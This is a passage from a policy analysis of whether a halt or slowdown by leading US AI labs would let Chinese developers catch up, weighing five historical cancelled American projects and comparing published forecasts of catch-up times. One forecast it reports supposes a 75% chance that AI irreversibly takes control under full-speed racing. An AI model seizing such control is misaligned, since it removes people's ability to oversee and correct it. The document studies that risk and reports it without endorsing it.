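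American policy also made Concorde harder to sell. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land, which ruled out routes across the country. A government that stops its own programme can also weaken a foreign one by closing its home market.

### Crewed Moon landings

NASA cancelled the last three planned Apollo missions in 1970 and made its final Moon landing in December 1972. The Soviet Union had been working in secret on its own landing, which depended on a giant rocket called the N1. All four N1 launches failed, the last of them in November 1972. The rocket's first stage had 30 engines, and the Soviet Union had not built a stand to fire them all together, so engineers could test the complete stage only by launching it. The government halted the programme in 1974, when an improved N1 was nearly ready to fly, and formally cancelled it two years later.

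By late 2026 no other country had landed anyone on the Moon, and the United States had not yet landed there again. NDTV's *NASA Artemis-II Success Sharpens Focus On China's 2030 Crewed Landing Goal* reports that four astronauts flew around it in April on NASA's Artemis II mission. The next mission, Artemis III, will stay in Earth orbit to practise docking with the new landers, and NASA plans a landing with Artemis IV in 2028, according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’*. Problems with the landers could delay the landing to 2030 or later.

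China plans to land two astronauts on the Moon before 2030. It has no rocket as powerful as Apollo's Saturn V, so it will launch the crew and the lander separately and join them in lunar orbit. *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* (David, 2026) reports that the programme's rule is to fly each mission without a crew before flying it with one. Таралеж's *Китай планира да изпрати астронавти на Луната преди 2030 г* gives the steps: a test of the crew ship in Earth orbit in 2027, an uncrewed Moon landing in 2028 and a docking of the two craft in lunar orbit in 2029. To meet its deadline, China would have to land the astronauts within months of that docking. If it succeeds, it will match Apollo about 57 years after the last American landing.

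The United States has also found it hard to restart Moon landings. It has spent 15 years on a new Moon rocket and still has no working lander, because the factories and teams that built the Apollo lander broke up long ago. An AI lab that kept its researchers and chips during a slowdown could resume much faster.

### Breeder reactors

A breeder reactor makes more fuel than it uses by producing plutonium from a common form of uranium that ordinary reactors mostly can't burn. The United States planned a 350-megawatt demonstration breeder at Clinch River in Tennessee. President Carter opposed it because he feared the spread of plutonium. Congress ended its funding in 1983, after the estimated cost had grown several times over.

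Other countries were also ahead in breeder reactors when the United States cancelled Clinch River in 1983. France had started its Phénix breeder in 1973, and the Soviet Union's 600-megawatt BN-600, running since 1980, exceeded Clinch River's planned output. France connected an even larger breeder, the 1,200-megawatt Superphénix, to its grid in 1986.

Most of these programmes later stopped. France decided to close Superphénix in 1997 after years of technical trouble and protests. Germany finished a breeder at Kalkar but never switched it on. Japan's Monju reactor started up in 1994, had a sodium fire the next year and ran very little before the government decided to close it in 2016. Breeders made sense only if uranium became scarce and expensive, which did not happen.

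Russia kept developing breeder reactors and connected the BN-800 to the grid in 2015, which shows that a state may continue with a technology for decades even when it isn't profitable. But the BN-800 came 35 years after its smaller predecessor, the BN-600, and breeders still supply only a tiny part of the world's electricity.

### Molten-salt reactors

China's thorium reactor is an example of a follower resuming American work long after it was abandoned. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a small reactor whose fuel was dissolved in molten salt. It ran from 1965 to 1969 and produced up to 7.4 megawatts of heat. Oak Ridge then designed a 1,000-megawatt power station, but the government preferred breeders of the Clinch River type and ended the molten-salt programme in the 1970s.

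Hardly anyone tried to continue Oak Ridge's work on molten-salt reactors after the United States cancelled it. Engineers in Shanghai considered a molten-salt power station in the early 1970s but switched to a conventional reactor. In 2011 the Chinese Academy of Sciences started a new programme, and its engineers based their first reactor directly on Oak Ridge's. The Chinese reactor achieved a chain reaction in October 2023, 54 years after Oak Ridge shut its reactor down.

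The Chinese reactor produces only 2 megawatts of heat, less than the American one. But its operators have gone further by adding thorium to the salt to breed new fuel, which Oak Ridge planned but never did in its reactor.

Most of the 54-year gap reflects a lack of interest. Once China decided to build a molten-salt reactor, it needed 12 years. Oak Ridge had taken about five, helped by what it had learned from a smaller one that it ran for a few days in 1954. China had Oak Ridge's published reports, but it still had to train specialists and find suppliers from scratch.

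### The five cases compared

| Cancelled American work | Foreign effort under way at the time | Whether it reached the American specification | Time after the United States stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider, 40 TeV (1993) | Yes, the LHC | No, 13.6 TeV so far | 62 to 81 years, on current plans |
| Boeing 2707, 250 passengers at almost Mach 3 (1971) | Yes, two aircraft already flying | No, about 100 passengers at Mach 2 | Not in 55 years |
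| Crewed Moon landings (1972) | Yes, but every N1 launch had failed | Not yet | About 57 years, if China keeps to its plan |
| Clinch River breeder, 350 megawatts (1983) | Yes, in several countries | Yes, 600 megawatts in the Soviet Union | Three years before the cancellation |
| Oak Ridge molten-salt reactor, 7.4 megawatts of heat (shut down 1969) | No lasting one | No, 2 megawatts of heat | 54 years to a smaller reactor |

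Four of the five specifications went unmet for decades. Someone who expects AI to stall after an American halt could cite this table, but it is evidence for that view only if the cases resemble AI.

### How well the cases fit AI

The first difference is that followers in AI have a stronger financial reason to continue than most of the foreign programmes did. The United States dropped several of its projects partly because they were unlikely to pay for themselves, and the same problem discouraged foreigners. Concorde had almost no buyers, and cheap uranium removed the reason to build breeder reactors. Frontier AI already brings in large revenues (see *How much Chinese and European firms can spend*), and a follower that passed the halted American labs could expect to take some of their customers.

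Colliders and Moon rockets also have to be finished before they are useful. Physicists had no use for the 23 kilometres of tunnel under Texas because an unfinished ring can't collide particles. Even on the fastest schedule for the 85-TeV collider, 22 years would pass between approval and the first experiments. An AI developer, by contrast, can train a slightly better model, sell it, and use the same chips for the next one. A frontier-scale cluster is a large purchase, but a developer can build it in stages and rent out any capacity it doesn't need. The decades in the table are therefore weak evidence of how long an AI follower would take.

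The Soviet Moon programme raises a different problem, because its purpose was to beat the Americans. That became impossible after the first Apollo landing in 1969, and Soviet leaders lost interest and turned to space stations. If the leading AI labs halted, the most valuable systems would still be unbuilt, so a follower would have more to gain by continuing. The Soviet decision to quit also shows only what a rival chose to do, not what followers could do at full speed, which is the question here. The four failed launches are more relevant, since they show that a capable state can still fail after years of effort.

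Finally, in two of the five cases, supersonic airliners and breeder reactors, the United States was behind Europe and the Soviet Union when it stopped. Those cases show how leaders behave after a follower drops out, whereas in an American AI slowdown the leader would slow down.

The collider case is the strongest precedent. The United States was ahead, but CERN had a mature programme of its own and kept going after the American cancellation. It took the lead and advanced the frontier, though not as far as the SSC would have. This took 16 years, a timescale that shouldn't be applied to AI because a collider is a single huge machine, but the pattern may still hold. A Chinese developer with a limited supply of chips might likewise pass the level at which American labs had stopped, yet remain below the level those labs would have reached by then if they had continued.

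CERN also had help that a Chinese AI developer might not get. The United States gave it money and equipment, and about 2,000 American researchers now work with the laboratory, more than from any other country. By contrast, the US government is trying to keep AI chips and methods from China, its main follower.

The molten-salt case supports only the narrow point that published research can remain useful for half a century after the people who did it have stopped. It doesn't support a broader one, because nobody has yet built a commercial molten-salt reactor, a small reactor doesn't require a giant project, and China wasn't racing the United States to build one. Much of what the leading AI labs know is unpublished, so a follower would have less to work from than China had from Oak Ridge.

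### A small sample, chosen by hand

These five cases are well known partly because the foreign efforts disappointed people or took so long. Projects that the United States dropped because a rival had already won attract less attention. One is ISABELLE, a collider on Long Island that the United States cancelled in July 1983, when it was partly built. Earlier that year, CERN had discovered the W and Z bosons, which ISABELLE was meant to study. CERN's collider had a higher energy than the 0.4 TeV planned for ISABELLE, but produced far fewer collisions than ISABELLE would have. Including ISABELLE, foreign projects reached the American energy or size in two of six cases instead of one of five.

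The choice of foreign counterpart also affects the conclusion. The SSC had a second rival, a Soviet collider near Moscow called UNK. Workers had finished its 21-kilometre tunnel by the mid-1990s, but Russia could not afford to complete the machine. Someone who compared the SSC only with UNK would conclude that the foreign effort had collapsed.

All five cases were also government projects, and governments tend to fund technology that companies would not pay for. Computer memory chips, a commercial technology, turned out differently. When Intel stopped making them in 1985, Japanese companies were already taking over the market, and they and later South Korean companies kept improving the chips for decades. Intel was no longer the leader by then, so this isn't a clean test either, but a sample of profitable technologies would probably include more followers that kept going.

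## Forecasts of how soon a follower would overtake

In the most specific published forecasts, China catches up about 12 months after the leading US labs halt. If the labs only slowed, most authors who have studied the question expect the United States would keep at least part of its lead. Politicians and commentators who think a slowdown would give China the lead rarely say how soon, but some of the evidence for their view is strong. Hardly anyone has forecast how fast a follower would advance the frontier after reaching it.

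### What the forecasts assume

The table lists the main forecasts. Two of them assume that nobody slows down, but they help to show how large a lead the United States might have before any slowdown. The lag is each author's estimate of how far Chinese developers are behind US developers at the start of the forecast.

| Forecast | What slows, and for how long | Lag | Chip controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
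| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Nothing | 3–6 months | Weak enforcement, or strong | US lead near zero by 2030, or kept to 2035 and beyond |
| Astral Codex Ten, November 2025 | US training costs rise 1–2%, permanently | 1–2 years, inferred from compute | Smuggling continues | US compute advantage falls from 10 times to 9.8 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Nothing | At least several months | Tightened, or left with loopholes | US lead of 12–24 months in 2028, or only a few months |
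| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | All US labs halt | 4–8 months | Not stated | China draws level after about 12 months |
| Parrack, October 2026 | US research, for no fixed period | A few months | US keeps 9 times China's compute | US can keep its lead |
| Gan, November 2026 | The leader halts | 6 months | Not modelled; compute doubles every 6 months on both sides | Level after 12 months, or 4.4 with equal compute |
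| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | US labs' compute or use of AI in research, for no fixed period | 6–7 months, or about 9 with unreleased models | Top US labs have 16 times the compute | US loses part of its lead, probably not all |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | US model releases, for example by 6 months | The same | The same | True gap stays the same or widens |

Almost all of these forecasts are about China and assume that every US lab slows. They leave out Meta and xAI, which could continue if only the three leading labs agreed to slow. Gan's estimate of 4.4 months, for a follower with as much compute as the leader, comes closest to a forecast for those two labs.

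In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) consider companies that stay outside a pact. Leicht warns that if even one major developer defects, the world faces almost as much risk as before. Neither estimates how long a follower would take to catch up, and Singer treats whether China would gain ground as an open question.

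### If the US labs halted

The AI Futures Project expects China to take longer than the lag to catch up because it would have nothing new to copy. Its August post gives no calculation for the 12 months, so the figure is the forecasters' judgement.

They conclude that a US slowdown alone can gain "at most a year or so", while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. To illustrate what the time might be worth, they suppose that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI irreversibly taking control, and that careful regulation lowers this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

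The forecasters are confident that a strict slowdown should begin roughly when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Their median dates for AI reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. The 12-month estimate is for August 2026, and the lead could be larger or smaller by the time such a slowdown begins.

Gan puts the 12 months into an economic model and shows what would change that figure. The follower's compute has a large effect, as does compute that accumulates while research is paused. In the model, if both countries paused for a year but kept building data centres, a follower that then resumed alone would catch up in 8.6 months. After a two-year pause, it would take 5.7 months.

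Gan and the AI Futures Project also differ on when to slow down. The AI Futures Project most wants extra time late, when AI is most dangerous but can also help most with safety research. Gan finds that two of the project's proposed rules, a monthly limit on risk and a ban on using the newest models for AI research, would raise the total risk of catastrophe if a follower kept racing. Both rules delay the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems of its own. This result depends partly on Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

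### If the labs only slowed down

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead because it has about nine times China's compute. If China put half of its compute into research, the United States could double that amount with about a ninth of its own. The American lead could then grow during a slowdown, with most US chips still free for customers and safety work.

This arithmetic treats the United States as one developer. At Parrack's lab-to-lab ratio of 3.5 to 1, a leading US lab could give up about 70% of its research compute before it fell below a Chinese counterpart, if both devote similar shares of their compute to research. That leaves considerable room for a slowdown, but much less than the national ratio would.

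ChinaTalk's writer similarly expects that limits on compute or on the use of AI in research would reduce the US lead by "a chunk" but probably not eliminate it. The writer concludes that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

The same writer is more optimistic about release delays. If Chinese labs gain about six months by following American ones, and US labs hold back each new model for six extra months, Chinese labs get new models to learn from about six months later. The gap between the two countries' best models might therefore change little.

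In November 2025, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of a much milder policy, the safety laws then under discussion in the United States. These would make the largest developers publish safety policies and test their models for catastrophic abilities. The tests might cost $25 million, or 0.1% of a $25 billion training run. People at AI labs told him that 1% was more realistic once he included staff, complexity and delay. Later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

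A 2% increase in cost would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times. Alexander equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the lead would shrink by three to six days. If the laws raised costs by 10%, it would shrink by only two to four weeks. His estimate is a good answer to the claim that these laws would make the US lose the race, but it doesn't apply to a halt or a large cut in research.

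### How the lead might change without a slowdown

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the better one for the United States, the government stops chip smuggling, restricts the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and curbs distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China can't match the major US releases of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the worse one, these loopholes remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

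A 12-to-24-month lead would give US labs more room to slow down, but Chinese developers might need only slightly longer than that to catch up. Part of the lead would come from stopping distillation, so Chinese developers would be doing more of their own research and would lose less if US labs halted.

The 2025 forecast from the AI Futures Project also depends on how strongly chip controls are enforced. With weak enforcement, the group thought China might make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, and that a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strong enforcement, it thought China might not make enough chips until the late 2030s. The group accepted that China would be in a strong position if AI did not begin to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s.

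Some shorter forecasts will soon be tested. A person quoted by The Business Times said Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027, a year after K3, if the company loses all the computing power it rents abroad. But some foreign data centres that already supply Chinese companies can apply to continue, and VOA reports that the US government will decide these requests case by case. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

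### The case that a slowdown would lose the lead

The simplest argument that a follower would overtake soon is that the lead is already short. David Sacks says the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", according to 80,000 Hours. If Chinese developers could keep their present pace without American models to copy, a nine-month US halt would erase that lead.

Other critics point to China's strength outside the frontier. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can also win by owning the open-weight models everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would hold back American open-weight models. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* describes a slowdown limited to US labs as a "unilateral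 handicap". It reports that US models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, fell from around 70% to about 30% in a year. These figures show that Chinese models are popular and cheap, which could help pay for further research, but they don't show that China could lead in capability.

Leaky chip controls are a more serious problem for a slowdown. Alexander, who thinks safety laws would cost almost nothing, cites IFP's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and if the US government also let Nvidia sell China better chips, it would fall to about 2. In Gan's model, a follower with half the leader's compute takes six months to catch up with a halted leader, then advances at about 70%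 of the leader's full pace. The national ratio is only a rough guide to a single developer's compute, but it shows that a change in export policy could quickly halve the 12-month estimate.

A follower might also erase the lead at once by stealing the leader's best model. Parrack and the AI Futures Project think security at US labs is too weak to rule this out.

A short lead could become decisive once AI does most of the research. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the second half of the progress takes only about three months. When the leader finished, a developer three months behind would be only halfway there. If the United States gave up even a few months of its lead, China might reach the most powerful systems first and have time to use them.

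Anthropic gives a smaller example from 2026. If a Chinese lab had built a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview before an American lab did, the Chinese government would have been first to get a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself. Anthropic thinks a government could put such abilities to military use within weeks.

A slowdown could go badly wrong if the US labs halted with a six-month lead and a Chinese developer stole their best model or got enough chips to catch up quickly. AI could then speed up the developer's research so much that the US government would have only weeks to notice and respond. Restarting American research might not help if training the next model took longer than those few weeks.

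The danger of theft also weakens the case for racing, because a slowdown would give the labs time to improve their security. But a slowdown would reduce that danger only if the labs used the time to do this, and a theft during a halt would do more harm because the leaders would not be moving on to better models.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would give anyone a lasting lead. They point out that returns usually diminish, that chips and electricity would limit the process, and that a rival would catch up once its own AI began to improve itself. But a lead could be decisive without lasting long. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, a thousandfold increase in top research talent would speed up progress by a factor of only 25, because compute would hold it back. Even at that rate, a six-month lead would equal more than 12 years of progress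 at the old pace.

If compute limits self-improving AI, the country with more chips should benefit more. That favours the United States as long as its labs keep working and its chip controls hold. The case against a slowdown is therefore strongest for a long halt with weak chip controls and poor security, and weak for a moderate slowdown in which US labs keep more research compute than their followers.

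### One case under three policies

Forecasters disagree partly because they have different policies in mind and partly because they assume different kinds of follower. To separate these causes, suppose a Chinese developer is 7 points behind on Epoch's index, which is six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The table shows who would be ahead after one year, according to the simple equation from *How a follower's speed changes once the leader slows*.

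The columns differ in how fast the follower could advance with nobody to copy. Sacks' argument fits a follower that could match the leaders' full pace. The square-root rule gives roughly half that pace for a lab with 3.5 times less compute than the leader. A fifth of the leaders' pace produces the AI Futures Project's 12-month catch-up time.

| Policy for one year | Follower's own research at the leaders' full pace | At half that pace | At a fifth of that pace |
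|---|---|---|---|
| US labs halt | Follower ahead by 7.0 points | Follower ahead by 2.1 | Level |
| US labs go at half speed | Level | US ahead by 2.6 | US ahead by 3.5 |
| US labs hold each model back six months | US ahead by 7.0 | US ahead by 10.7 | US ahead by 11.8 |

If the leading US labs halted, the three followers would catch up after 6, 8.3 and 12 months. If the US labs restarted at full speed after a year, they would keep their lead over the slowest follower and regain it from the middle one in under four months. They would stay behind the fastest one unless they copied it or found a way to speed up.

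If the US labs slow to half speed, they keep some of their lead over both followers that depend on them. The fully independent follower catches up at the end of the year and would overtake them if the slowdown continued.

Release delays have a different effect because the US labs keep advancing in private. The calculation assumes that followers learn only from released models, so they see nothing new for the first six months. In that time they come within about 2 points of the best public model or match it, but the true gap is still 7 to 9 points. A government that looked only at public models could easily conclude that China had caught up. If followers also learned from stolen secrets or departing staff, the true gap would grow less than the table shows.

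The results depend more on the policy than on the follower. Changing the policy (moving down a column) changes the gap by 12 to 14 points, while changing the follower (moving across a row) changes it by 3.5 to 7. Two people who agree about China could therefore make opposite forecasts because one takes "slowing down" to mean a halt and the other takes it to mean longer safety tests.

### Drawing level and moving the frontier on

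Most of the forecasts stop when the follower catches up. Even warnings that China could take the lead tend to be vague about what happens after it catches up. Anthropic's summary, for instance, says China could overtake the United States if policymakers fail to act, but the detailed scenario keeps Chinese models slightly behind.

mtslive doubts that labs dependent on American models could take over when those models stop improving. This is a reason to question the usual forecast, but it doesn't tell us how fast the labs could go by themselves. The clearest number is still Gan's 13% of the leader's full pace, which he derived from the 12-month catch-up time.

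In the calculation for a one-year halt, the frontier's progress depends on the follower's own pace. The frontier would have risen 14 points that year if nobody had slowed. It still rises 7 points with the fully independent follower, about 2 with the middle one, and not at all with the slowest. The halt therefore delays the most advanced systems by 6, 10 and 12 months, respectively. There is a delay even with the fully independent follower because it needs time to close the gap.

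The difference grows in a longer halt. After the first year, each further year of halting would gain no additional time against the fully independent follower, six months against the middle one, and almost ten months against the slowest. The AI Futures Project's limit of about a year applies to how long the United States can halt and stay ahead. If the goal is only to delay the most dangerous systems, a longer halt could gain more time than that, but they would then come from China.

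### Why the agreement counts for less than it seems

Several of the forecasts share the same inputs. Gan takes the lag, the catch-up time, the 18-month scenario and the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project, so his result is not independent of the project's.

ChinaTalk's forecast relies on Epoch's measurements of the lag and on IFP's estimates of compute and distillation. 80,000 Hours uses the same 16-to-1 compute ratio. Alexander's argument about chip exports also relies on IFP's work. He helped write *AI 2027*, the scenario behind the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast. If IFP has overestimated how much Chinese labs gain from distillation, several authors have probably underestimated how well those labs could do alone.

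Many of the estimates also come from people with similar views. Parrack assumes that slowing down is good for safety and asks whether the United States can do it without being overtaken. The AI Futures Project wants an international slowdown, and Anthropic wants tighter chip controls. This doesn't make their estimates wrong, but people who oppose a slowdown have published far less modelling that could expose mistakes. The 12-month catch-up time most needs an independent check, because it comes from one group's judgement and no leading country has yet halted its AI research.
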